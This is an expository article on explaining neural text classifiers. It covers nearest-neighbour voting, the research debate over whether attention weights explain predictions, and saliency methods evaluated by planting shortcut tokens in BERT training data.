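# Ante-hoc and post-hoc explanations for neural text classifiers: attention, saliency and nearest-neighbour voting

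## What a text classifier computes and what counts as explaining it

Text classification assigns a text one label from a fixed set. For example, a mail program sorts messages into spam and not spam, and a shop sorts customer reviews by whether the writer was pleased. Most current systems are neural networks that learn from texts labelled by people. They are often accurate, but it is hard to find out why one of them gave a particular text its label. One approach is to take a trained classifier and work out which words influenced its choice, usually by highlighting them. Another is to build a classifier whose way of choosing a label is simple enough to serve as the explanation. Such a classifier might look up the most similar labelled texts and choose the most common label among them.

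### From a review to a label

A classifier might have to label the film review "Slow start, but the last hour is superb" as positive or negative. *Task-Specific Embeddings for Ante-Hoc Explainable Text Classification* (Halder, Krapac and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual design as one that relies mainly on an encoder, a neural network that turns a text into a vector, or list of numbers. The paper's encoder is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. A program cuts the review into words and pieces of words, and BERT gives each piece a vector. Over a stack of layers, BERT then mixes each vector with those of the other pieces, so that the vector for "superb" comes to depend on "slow" and "but". BERT also places a marker in front of every text, and the marker's vector at the last layer represents the whole review and is called its embedding. In the smaller of the two original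 BERT models, the embedding has 768 numbers.

The last layer, the softmax classifier, turns the embedding into one probability per label. It holds a list of 768 weights for each label, multiplies embedding and weights number by number, and adds up the products to get a score:

s(c) = w(c) · h + b(c)

p(c) = exp(s(c)) / Σ exp(s(j)), summed over all labels j

Here h is the embedding, w(c) the weights for label c, and b(c) a constant. If the review scores 1.2 for positive and −0.3 for negative, positive gets a probability of 0.82. Training adjusts the encoder and the last layer together until the correct labels tend to get high probabilities.

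Inspecting this arithmetic does not help much. Anyone can print out the 768 numbers in an embedding, but nothing in training ties any one of them to a nameable concept such as praise or pace. The softmax classifier uses only the sums of products of these numbers and the last layer's weights, so rotating all the embeddings and those weights in the same way would change the individual numbers without changing any prediction.

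Older representations such as bag-of-words did not have this problem. A bag-of-words vector has one position for each word in the vocabulary and counts how often that word occurs, so a 1 in the "superb" position means that "superb" occurs once in the text. But the vector discards word order, and Wang, Shen and Huang (2025) note in *LDIR* that it performs poorly compared with modern embeddings, whose values they call hard to trace.

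*Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) uses embeddings in which each position holds the answer to a yes/no question. A sentence about a study on exercise and health becomes 1, 0, 1 if the questions ask whether it is about health, whether it is about politics, and whether it describes research. Each position is readable, but there are many of them. Oda and colleagues built four sets, from 213 questions to 13,914, and judged the set of 3,462 the best balance between performance and the effort of reading. Regression models produce the answers from an ordinary, unreadable embedding, so a reader can see which answers the system produced but not how it produced them.

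### Explaining afterwards and explaining by design

Sokol and Flach (2019), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, sort explanation methods by whether the explanation comes from the same model as the prediction. By their definition, explaining a linear regression by its own weights is ante-hoc, while explaining a model through a second, simpler model that imitates it around one input is post-hoc.

The distinction between ante-hoc and post-hoc explanations needs a small adjustment for text classifiers, because some popular explanations involve no second model. An attention weight, for example, is the share that one position's vector receives when a model averages over a text, with the shares summing to one. The classifier computes these weights itself, and researchers have debated at length whether reading them explains a prediction. To cover such cases, we can define a post-hoc explanation as an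 account of a prediction that a separate step or reading produces after the model has made it. An ante-hoc explanation, also called transparency by design, consists of the steps that designers built the model to take when it predicts. Saliency scores, which are numbers rating each input word's importance to one prediction, are post-hoc, although computing them need not involve a second model either. Some methods compute a word's score from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as the word's vector moves a little, and others delete or replace the word and run the model again.

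Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued for using interpretable models when the stakes are high. A post-hoc explanation cannot match its model everywhere, because if it did, it would be equivalent to the model and the original would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are. Even when the explanation and the model give the same output, they may do so for different reasons.

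Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of doing the same. But race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a stand-in that uses race can reproduce the outputs of a model that does not. Highlights are also incomplete as explanations, because they show which region a network responded to but not what it did with that region. In a picture that Rudin reproduces, the highlighted regions supporting "Siberian husky" look almost the same as those supporting "transverse flute".

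Part of this case transfers less easily to text, because Rudin's claim that interpretable models are seldom less accurate applies mainly to tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of past offences. A review has no such columns, and much of a text classifier's accuracy comes from its encoder, the part that is hardest to interpret. Recent work on language models suggests that the loss in accuracy may still be modest. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained a model of eight billion parameters that lets users trace its output to input words, named concepts and training data. It came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

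### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for strictly separating the faithfulness of an explanation from its plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what produced the prediction. Plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person, and an explanation can have either property without the other.

A highlight on "superb" is a plausible explanation of a positive label. But suppose the training reviews containing "last hour" happened to be mostly positive, and the network relied on that phrase. The phrase would be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a good reason for it. The highlight on "superb" would then be unfaithful, and the reader would have no reason to suspect it.

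Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system to show that an explanation can be useful without being faithful at all. The system highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who see the highlights will get better at judging when to rely on the classifier, even though the highlights don't reflect how it works. So neither an improvement in users' performance nor people's opinion of an explanation is evidence that it is faithful.

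Researchers have to test an explanation on the model itself, for instance by deleting the highlighted words and checking whether the prediction changes. Even this test relies on the assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg report without endorsing, that each word contributes independently of the others. In the film review, "but" matters only in combination with the clauses on either side of it.

Jacovi and Goldberg are also suspicious of built-in explanations and think that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" still has to be verified. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) says instead that models transparent by design guarantee an exact explanation. They can both be right. An explanation that lists the steps a model computed is exact about those steps, but other steps may have mattered more, and that has to be checked. In a text classifier,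 the encoder has usually processed the text before the listed steps begin. Jacovi and Goldberg also think that judging an explanation simply faithful or unfaithful is too strict, since every explanation simplifies the model and will be wrong for some input. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which model and which inputs.

### The nearest-neighbour rule

The decision procedure that people most readily offer as its own explanation needs no softmax classifier. Store the embedding and the label of every training text. This store is the index. When a new review arrives, compute its embedding, find the k stored embeddings that lie closest to it, and predict the label that most of them carry:

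ŷ(x) = the label c for which Σ 1[yᵢ = c] is largest, summed over the texts i in Nₖ(x)

Nₖ(x) is the set of the k training texts nearest to x, called its neighbours, yᵢ is the label of text i, and 1[…] equals 1 when the bracketed condition holds and 0 otherwise. The prediction is a nearest-neighbour vote, so with k = 5, three positive neighbours and two negative ones give a positive prediction. An odd k prevents ties when there are two labels, but with more labels ties can still occur, and the programmer has to choose how to break them. Halder and colleagues built a classifier of this kind on BERT embeddings.

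Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, trace the idea of nearest-neighbour classification to the *Book of Optics* by the early 11th-century scholar Alhazen, who described recognising an object as finding a similar form in memory. The match is loose because, as the pattern recognition website 37steps points out, Alhazen also described the mind forming a general image from many individual ones, which is closer to comparing with an average. Some modern classifiers do something similar with prototypes, which are learned vectors that each represent a group of training texts.

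Fix and Hodges (1951), in *Discriminatory Analysis*, a report for the US Air Force School of Aviation Medicine, turned the idea into a statistical method for deciding which of two populations an observation came from. Existing procedures assumed that the populations followed, say, normal distributions, and Fix and Hodges expected very bad results where the assumption failed. They proposed to choose a number k, find the k points nearest the new observation in the two samples combined, and compare how many came from each sample. They proved that as the samples grow, the decision agrees almost surely with that of the best procedure available to someone who knows both distributions, provided that k also grows, but more slowly than the samples.

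In early 1966 a student, Peter Hart, walked into Thomas Cover's office at Stanford and asked whether the rule had any good theoretical properties. Their answer, published in 1967, concerns a single neighbour and a sample that grows without limit. Let R* be the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach with the same features. The error rate of the nearest-neighbour rule is then at most

2R*(1 − R*)

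which is never more than twice R*. If the best possible classifier errs on 5% of cases, a single neighbour errs on at most 9.5%. Cover and Hart needed some conditions on the data, and Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, gave short proofs that the bound holds for every distribution.

In outline, the bound holds because the nearest neighbour in a very large sample lies almost at the same point as the new observation. If a share η of observations at that point are positive, the new label and the neighbour's label behave like two independent draws, so they differ with probability 2η(1 − η). The best classifier predicts the more common label there and is wrong with probability r, the smaller of η and 1 − η. Predicting the neighbour's label is therefore wrong with probability 2r(1 − r), and averaging over all points gives the bound.

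For texts, the phrase "the same features" matters a lot, because the features are the embedding. If an encoder maps favourable and unfavourable reviews to the same place, R* is high, and storing more reviews will not lower it.

### Four questions inside "why this label?"

Someone who asks why the review came out as positive may want to know any of four things:

- Which words mattered? Perhaps "superb", perhaps "last hour".
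- Which training texts mattered? An answer names labelled reviews.
- What rule did the classifier apply? An answer describes the step from the input to the label.
- What would have changed the answer? It might be a different word in the review, or a different label on a stored one.

Sokol and Flach draw similar distinctions, following older work on expert systems. They separate explanations that relate features to predictions from those that relate training items to predictions, and treat contrasts as another kind of explanation.

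The question about training texts is ambiguous. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) distinguishes similar examples, which are closest to the input, from influential instances, which most affected the trained model. A stored review can be very close to the new one even if it had almost no effect on the encoder's weights.

| Question | Softmax classifier | Nearest-neighbour vote |
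|---|---|---|
| Which words mattered? | No direct answer | No direct answer |
| Which training texts mattered? | No direct answer; their effect is dispersed in the weights | The k neighbours, though not the texts that shaped the encoder |
| What rule did the classifier apply? | A weighted sum of unreadable numbers | A majority among the closest texts, with closeness measured in unreadable numbers |
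| What would have changed the answer? | Found only by trying other inputs | Visible for the neighbours' labels; for words, found only by trying other inputs |

When the neighbours vote three to two for positive, a reader can see that relabelling one positive neighbour would flip the result, but not which edit to the review would bring in different neighbours.

### Why the vote counts as transparent, and when it stops being so

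Chen and Shah call nearest-neighbour methods interpretable because they show the evidence for each prediction. When a prediction is wrong, a practitioner can look at the neighbours, see why they carry the wrong label, and often get a hint for choosing better features or a better distance. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, add that the procedure resembles how people decide from experience of similar cases, and that a user can change k and see whether the prediction changes.

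They also define three grades of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole of it in their head, and decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation makes sense on its own. If a person can understand only the procedure, the model is algorithmically transparent, which is the lowest grade. A nearest-neighbour classifier can fall into any of the three. It is not simulatable if k is very large, and not decomposable if its features or distances are complicated. Rudin cites the old estimate that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. By that estimate, a person can handle five neighbours but not fifty. Billa and colleagues simply place the method in the lowest grade.

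The number of dimensions is the more serious obstacle for text. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and Romero Orth (2025), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, argue that showing the neighbours becomes impractical once each vector has hundreds or thousands of features of unknown relative importance. They instead look for the smallest set of features that guarantees the label, or the smallest change to the input that would alter it. Gradients, the usual tool for finding important features, do not apply directly. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) points out that the vote is not differentiable, because it stays constant as the input moves and then jumps. The paper proposes rewriting the classifier as a small neural network with the same decision boundary and explaining that network instead.

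By these standards, a vote over 768-number embeddings is transparent only in its procedure. It feels more transparent than that because the user reads the neighbouring reviews, not their vectors, and supplies a reason for the resemblance. Poché and colleagues warn that this reason may be wrong. For example, a person shown two red, round objects may credit the colour when the model responded to the shape. If the nearest neighbour of the film review were "Dull first half, brilliant ending", most readers would assume that the encoder placed the two close together because both turn from blame to praise, when it might have done so because both are short.

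## Attention weights on a film review: the dispute over whether they explain a prediction

Many text classifiers compute attention weights, which set how much the vector at each position in a text contributes to an average. These weights seem to show which words mattered, and obtaining them takes no extra computation. Colouring each word by its weight gives a heatmap that often looks sensible, with the strongest colour on words such as "superb" or "waste". In 2019 researchers began to argue about whether such a heatmap explains the prediction.

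### The weights and the vectors they multiply

The argument started from a fairly simple classifier. An encoder turns a text of T words into T vectors, h₁ to h_T, known as hidden states. An attention component averages them, and a last layer turns the average into a probability:

eₜ = v · tanh(W hₜ)

αₜ = exp(eₜ) / Σ exp(eⱼ), summed over all positions j

z = Σ αₜ hₜ, summed over all positions t

p = σ(θ · z)

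Here αₜ is the attention weight of position t, and p is the probability of the positive label. Training sets the matrix W and the vectors v and θ. The function tanh maps each number to between −1 and 1, and σ maps the final score to between 0 and 1.

In most of the experiments the encoder was a BiLSTM, a network that processes the text once in each direction and updates a running summary, called the hidden state, at each word. In the review "Slow start, but the last hour is superb", the hidden state at "superb" can therefore hold information about "slow", "but" and every other word. An attention weight of 0.6 at that position applies to this mixture, but the heatmap shows it as the weight of "superb" alone.

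The weighted average is ante-hoc because designers built the model to compute it. It is exactly true that the hidden state at "superb" made up 60% of the average. The claim that the review was classified as positive because of "superb" is post-hoc, because someone infers it from the weights after the prediction. It also assumes that the hidden state at a position mainly represents the word there and that a large weight means a large effect on the output.

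The formula shows how a large weight can have a small effect. The score that goes into σ is a sum over positions:

θ · z = Σ αₜ (θ · hₜ)

Position t adds its attention weight times θ · hₜ to the score. Suppose "hour" has a weight of 0.5 and θ · hₜ is 0.1 there, while "superb" has a weight of 0.2 and θ · hₜ is 4. Then "hour" adds 0.05 and "superb" adds 0.8, yet "hour" gets the stronger colour.

### "Waste" and "was"

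In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) proposed that if attention weights explain predictions faithfully, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They trained binary classifiers on seven datasets, including IMDB film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge summaries, and also trained models for question answering and inference.

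One of the film reviews calls the film "a waste of time". The BiLSTM gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, with heavy attention on "waste". Jain and Wallace then kept the rest of the model fixed and found a different set of attention weights that emphasised "was" but still produced an output of 0.01. Someone shown only the second heatmap would conclude that the word "was" led the classifier to rate the review as negative.

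Kendall's τ measures how closely attention and another measure agree when they rank the words in a text. It is the share of word pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation. For the BiLSTM on IMDB, the average τ between attention weights and gradient scores was 0.37, so the two rankings agreed on about 68% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. On posts about hockey and baseball from the 20 Newsgroups collection, τ was about 0.1. Deleting one word at a time and recording the change in output gave similar results, with a τ of about 0.3 against attention on IMDB.

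Jain and Wallace also trained a classifier whose encoder processes each word separately, so that no information is mixed between words before attention is applied. With this encoder, τ between attention and gradients rose to about 0.65 on both IMDB and 20 Newsgroups. This is perhaps the most informative result in the paper, because only the encoder changed. It also counts against their own suspicion that irrelevant words in long texts artificially lower τ, since those words were present for both encoders.

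To test the other property, they shuffled each text's weights among its positions 100 times, kept the hidden states fixed, and recorded the median change in output. For the "waste" review, it was 0.006. They then searched for "adversarial" weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but kept the output within 0.01 of its original value. For many texts, the search found weights that differed from the originals by nearly the maximum their measure allows.

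An output of 0.01 corresponds to a score of about −4.6. If θ · hₜ is near −4.6 at every position, any set of weights that sums to one gives nearly the same output. A BiLSTM could produce this result by encoding the review's overall sentiment in every hidden state. Putting the weight on "was" would then work as well as putting it on "waste", because the hidden state at "was" carries information about "waste".

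The exception in the data fits this account. When the task was to recognise whether a discharge summary had been coded for diabetes, moving the weights did change the output for summaries that the model labelled as positive. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few highly indicative words determine those predictions. If the evidence stays at the positions of those words, the output depends on how much weight they receive.

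### A reply that kept half of the findings

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the substitute weights. In a trained classifier, a component trained together with the encoder and the last layer produces the weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from that component and chosen new ones for each text separately. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, and there is a great deal of freedom in choosing 179 weights that need only produce one number. Nobody had shown that any trained model would produce the "was" heatmap. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged this limitation, noting that such weights might be unlikely under the attention component itself.

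Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The simplest is to train a classifier with equal weights at every position, to see whether it needs attention at all. Another is to train the same classifier with attention eight times from different random starting points, to see how much the weights vary by chance. On short film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), the weights varied surprisingly little. On discharge summaries for patients without diabetes, they varied so much that Jain and Wallace's extreme substitute weights look less remarkable.

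A further test imposes the BiLSTM's attention weights on a simpler model that sees each word alone. If the weights pick out useful words, the simpler model should perform better with them. For comparison, Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested weights from an adversarial BiLSTM, which they trained to match the ordinary BiLSTM's outputs while using very different attention weights. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

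| Dataset | BiLSTM, learned attention | BiLSTM, equal weights | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, BiLSTM's weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | – | – | – |
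| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | – | – | – |

On the two news datasets, using equal attention weights barely reduced accuracy, so Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded both as unsuitable for testing whether attention explains predictions. Excluding them is fair to attention as a mechanism, but the result is a problem for anyone who shows heatmaps to users, because a classifier can display a detailed pattern of weights that contributes almost nothing to its accuracy.

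The guide test is the better argument for attention. On all four datasets, the BiLSTM's weights helped the simple model more than equal weights did, and more than the weights it learned for itself. The adversary's weights were much worse guides, except on the anemia task. So ordinary training tends to put weight on words that are useful for predicting the label.

The BiLSTM may not have relied on those words, however. On IMDB, the adversarial BiLSTM whose attention weights scored only 0.700 as guides had an F1 of 0.905 itself, as good as the ordinary model, and its outputs differed from the ordinary model's by about 0.02 on average. It was a single trained model, consistent over the whole dataset, so the objection to choosing weights text by text largely doesn't apply. A BiLSTM can therefore classify film reviews just as well when its attention falls on unhelpful words. Wiegreffe and Pinter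 acknowledge that such adversaries exist for some tasks and that their curves mostly support the view that attention is easy to manipulate, though they show that Jain and Wallace's method exaggerated how easy it is.

### "An explanation, not the explanation"

People remember the reply for its claim that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation". The original heatmap is not false just because a second one exists.

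A prediction can have more than one sufficient reason. Suppose a review calls a film both "dull" and "badly acted", and either phrase alone would have led to a negative label. A heatmap that highlights only "dull" is then true but incomplete, and another that highlights only "badly acted" does not refute it. Jain and Wallace allow for such cases, although they think the model should highlight both phrases.

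The heatmap that highlights "was" is different, because no one thinks that word is a second, independent reason to call the review negative. If both heatmaps are correct, they are correct about hidden states, each of which happened to encode the negative verdict. But the reader sees highlighted words, so at least one of the heatmaps misleads them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's defence of attention depends on what one wants from an explanation. If it only has to be plausible, the existence of alternative explanations is no objection, and the way to test it is to ask people. If it has to be faithful, they accept the logic of Jain and Wallace's test: when a model can produce very different weights for the same prediction, the weights do not show how it got from input to output. Their argument therefore supports attention as a source of plausible explanations but leaves the dispute over faithfulness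 mostly unchanged.

The later paper *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a model that weighs the sentences of a legal case, treats the weights as "an explanation", and tests them by removing the sentences with the highest weights to see whether the prediction changes. Removing text from the input is a stronger test than reassigning attention weights, because the encoder cannot carry the removed text's content into neighbouring hidden states.

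### Erasing weights one by one

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, also from 2019, Serrano and Smith tested whether large weights mark important hidden states, which is a weaker claim than that they mark important words. They took a trained classifier, set one attention weight to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and reran only the last layer. They did this for topic labels on Yahoo questions and for star ratings of films, businesses and products.

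Some of Serrano and Smith's models first build a vector for each sentence and then apply attention to the sentences. On IMDB ratings, with ten possible labels, removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the predicted label for 14.4% of reviews, while removing a random other sentence changed it for 3.6%. Attention therefore carries some information about importance. But for 84.2% of reviews neither removal changed the label, so in most cases the prediction did not depend on keeping the top sentence. Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence is often spread out, for example when several sentences each show that a question is about sport.

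They therefore erased hidden states cumulatively, starting from the top of a ranking, until the label changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They ranked the states by attention, at random, by gradient (how strongly the output reacts to each attention weight), and by the product of gradient and weight. Ranking by attention usually needed fewer removals than the random order. But in ten of the sixteen models with encoders, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals than ranking by attention for more than half of the texts. In models that apply attention directly to words, the label often stayed the same even after they removed a large part of several hundred positions, including every position with a sizeable weight.

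It makes sense that the product of weight and gradient did well. In the simple classifier above, the gradient of the score with respect to αₜ is θ · hₜ, so the product is exactly what position t adds to the score. The weight alone omits the factor θ · hₜ.

Serrano and Smith also varied how far the encoder mixes words. With a convolutional encoder, which combines each word only with its close neighbours, labels changed after far fewer removals than with a recurrent encoder like the BiLSTM. With no encoder, they changed even sooner, and attention did about as well as gradients or better. Together with Jain and Wallace's results for an averaging encoder, this is good evidence that much of the problem with attention as an explanation comes from the mixing before the attention step. But mixing is also what makes encoders useful. On IMDB, the word-level model reached an accuracy of 49.1% with a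 recurrent encoder and 45.4% without an encoder.

*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022) reports a result more favourable to attention. It measures how much information hidden states contain about a classifier's output. With a BiLSTM and the additive attention given above, hidden states with higher weights tended to contain more of this information, but the order became unreliable where weights were close together. The measure pools the top-weighted hidden states of all texts, then the second-ranked ones, and so on. The result therefore supports a claim about attention on average, whereas someone looking at a heatmap usually wants to know about one review.

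### Should explanation methods agree with each other?

Jain and Wallace criticised attention for ranking words differently from gradients. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) applied the same standard to five newer explanation methods: LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text, and four methods (Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two variants of SHAP) that divide the output among the words using gradients or similar quantities. Across five datasets and two kinds of model, the five methods agreed with one another at an average τ of 0.22 and with attention at 0.17.

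In DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the average agreement was 0.09 among the five methods and 0.16 between those methods and attention, so disagreement would disqualify all of them if it disqualified any. Neely and colleagues conclude that agreement tells us little unless we assume a single correct ranking of the words, which they see no reason to do. A ranking reduces a complicated computation to one list, and several different lists may do this equally well.

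Their results for the BiLSTM are more favourable to Jain and Wallace. On film reviews and SST sentences, the five methods agreed with one another at 0.54 and with attention at only about 0.17. Part of the 0.54 reflects similarities between the methods, though. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists conditions under which DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients become equivalent, so agreement between those two is not independent evidence. LIME works quite differently, and on the IMDB reviews its average agreement with the other four was 0.24, only slightly higher than attention's 0.23.

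Sarpong and Commey propose that a disagreement between two explanation methods is informative about the model only to the extent that both methods rest on the same choices, such as what it means for a word to be absent and what to compare the input with. Attention and gradients measure different things, so by this rule a low τ between them proves little. Jain and Wallace's comparison of encoders is still informative, because it keeps both measures the same and changes the model. The gap between their correlations of 0.37 and 0.65 therefore matters much more than the low value of 0.37 itself.

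### Attention in transformers

Most of this evidence comes from classifiers with a single attention step near the end. BERT and its successors are transformers, in which attention is also the way the encoder mixes words. Each layer contains several attention components called heads, and each head computes

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

where Q and K hold two learned projections of the positions' vectors and d is the length of a projected vector. Row i of A contains the shares with which position i averages over the text. The usual BERT model has twelve layers with twelve heads each, hence 144 such tables for one review, and someone has to decide how to turn them into one heatmap.

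Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, follows the shares through the layers. Sarpong and Commey give it as a product of matrices, one per layer:

R = Π (A⁽ˡ⁾ + I) / 2

Here A⁽ˡ⁾ is the attention table of layer l, averaged over its heads, and the identity matrix I represents the part of each vector that passes through the layer unchanged. The explanation for a classification is the rollout row for the marker that BERT places in front of the text. Suppose that in the last of two layers the marker attends to "superb" with weight 0.8 and to "but" with weight 0.2. In the layer below, "superb" attends to "but" with weight 0.6 and to itself with weight 0.4, while the other positions attend only to themselves. The last layer's weights favour "superb" by four to one. Rollout assigns 0.28 to "superb", 0.22 to "but" and the remaining 0.5 to the marker itself, because some of the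 information that reached the marker through "superb" had come from "but".

So rollout deals with the mixing of words and assumes that attention weights alone describe how information combines. It leaves out what the vectors contain and what the other parts of each layer do to them. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Abnar and Zuidema's way of tracing attention across layers agrees better with gradient and deletion scores than raw attention does. Neely and colleagues distrust this kind of evidence, although they used rollout themselves.

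*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) compared BERT explanations with the words that annotators had marked as the reasons for a label. On SST, raw attention from the last layer reached an F1 of 0.327, compared with 0.258 for random highlighting and 0.133 for rollout. A small network trained on two other tasks to turn attention weights into human-like highlights scored 0.398. These scores concern plausibility, or how convincing people find the heatmaps. They don't show whether BERT relied on the highlighted words, because a network trained to imitate annotators will produce highlights that annotators like either way.

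*Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) tests faithfulness by masking the words that each method ranked highest and measuring the average drop in BERT's output for the predicted label. On IMDB reviews, the drop was 0.039 for a random ranking, 0.133 for the marker's attention weights, 0.178 for SHAP, and 0.236 for attention weights multiplied by gradients. On AG News, SHAP did better than the combined method. Attention alone therefore does much better than a random ranking in a transformer too, and it again improves greatly when combined with gradients, which add the missing information about each word's effect on the output.

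Eggen and colleagues accept that attention weights do not directly determine the output, but they defend the use of attention for its "architectural faithfulness". They argue that an explanation of a transformer should preferably use its core mechanism, and that tests based on the output undervalue what attention reveals about how information passes between words. They also repeat Wiegreffe and Pinter's point that changing the attention weights without retraining leaves a model that no training would have produced.

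*Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs* (2025) adds a training penalty that shapes where a language model's attention goes, and claims that this leaves no gap between explanation and mechanism. By contrast, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that establishing a cause requires intervening on the model, not just looking at attention weights. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) says that people now often treat attention as a visualisation aid.

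The fact that attention is part of the model's computation is a good reason to examine it when studying how information moves through a transformer, but a weak reason to treat the weights as grounds for a label. In Jain and Wallace's BiLSTM, everything the last layer received had passed through the attention-weighted average, yet the output was still 0.01 when the weight moved from "waste" to "was".

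## Saliency scores tested with planted shortcuts

Saliency scores are meant to estimate how a position's vector affects the output, which attention weights don't measure. Researchers have proposed dozens of saliency methods, and these can score the same word very differently.

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) applied four common saliency methods to a BERT classifier's prediction for an example sentence containing the name "eastwood". The sentence came from SST2, a collection of film-review sentences with two labels. One method gave the name the highest score, another ranked it in the middle, and the other two gave it the lowest. A developer who suspects that the classifier has learned to associate certain names with a label could not tell from these scores whether the sentence supports the suspicion.

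### Four ways to score a word

Each word enters the network as a vector of its own, xᵢ, before the encoder mixes anything. Let f be the classifier's score for a label, before the last step turns it into a probability. The gradient gᵢ lists how fast f changes as each number in xᵢ changes. To get one score per word, someone has to reduce this list to a single number. The gradient norm is its length:

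sᵢ = ‖gᵢ‖ = √(Σ gᵢ,d²), summed over the numbers d in the list

Gradient times input multiplies the gradient and the word's vector number by number and adds up the products:

sᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ

The two can rank the same words differently, as in this small made-up example with two numbers per vector:

| Word | Vector | Gradient | Gradient norm | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 2 |
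| but | (0.5, 1) | (2, −1) | 2.24 | 0 |

The gradient norm ranks "but" first, and gradient times input ranks "superb" first. Both scores are calculated correctly, but they measure different things. The norm measures how fast f would change if the word's vector moved in the direction to which f is most sensitive. Gradient times input estimates how much f would fall if the vector shrank to zero, and for "but" the two parts of that estimate cancel.

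Both scores use only the slope of f at the actual input, which can be misleading. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Raising x from 0 to 1 raises f by 0.993, but at x = 1 the curve is almost flat and the gradient is only 0.034. The same may happen with a review full of praise, where adding or removing one word of praise hardly changes the output, so each word of praise gets a low score.

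Integrated gradients avoids this problem by starting from a baseline b, which stands for an input without information. It averages the gradients at m points on the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

sᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) Σ gᵢ(b + (k/m)(x − b)), summed over k = 1, …, m

With enough points, the scores add up to the difference between f at the input and f at the baseline, so in the example x gets the full 0.993. How the method divides the total among several words depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey use the example f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), where the output would be 0 if either part were 0. Starting from (0, 0), each part gets 0.5. Starting from (1, 0), the first part gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second changes. For text, people use a vector of zeros or the vector of a marker for padding, an unknown word or a masked word. None of these is obviously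 the right way to represent a missing word.

LIME needs no gradients. It fits a linear function to the classifier's outputs on many copies of the text with random words missing:

choose φ₀, …, φₙ to minimise Σ π(z) (f(x_z) − φ₀ − Σ φᵢzᵢ)², summed over the copies z

Here zᵢ is 1 if the copy keeps word i and 0 if not, x_z is the copy, and π(z) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. The fitted number φᵢ is the score of word i.

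### Planting a shortcut

Researchers usually can't check a saliency score because they don't know which words the classifier relied on. Bastings and colleagues got around this by planting shortcuts in the training data, so they knew which words the scores should highlight.

They modelled their shortcuts on a real one. Earlier studies had found that BERT classifiers trained on IMDB reviews largely ignore the text when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". The "3" alone says nothing about the label, because its meaning depends on the tokens around it and on their order. Bastings and colleagues therefore planted three types of shortcut, made of invented tokens that the original data did not contain. If we call the tokens A, B and C, the types are:

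- Single token: A makes the label negative, and B makes it positive.
- Token in context: A and B have these effects only if C also occurs in the text.
- Ordered pair: A before B makes the label negative, and B before A makes it positive. Neither token means anything alone.

To make a synthetic example, they drew a text at random from the dataset, inserted the tokens at random positions, and assigned the label the shortcut required, regardless of what the text said. These examples made each training set 20% larger, so about one training text in six was synthetic. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted single invented tokens into some of the original texts without changing their labels. Otherwise the classifier might have learned to treat any text with an invented token as a different kind of input.

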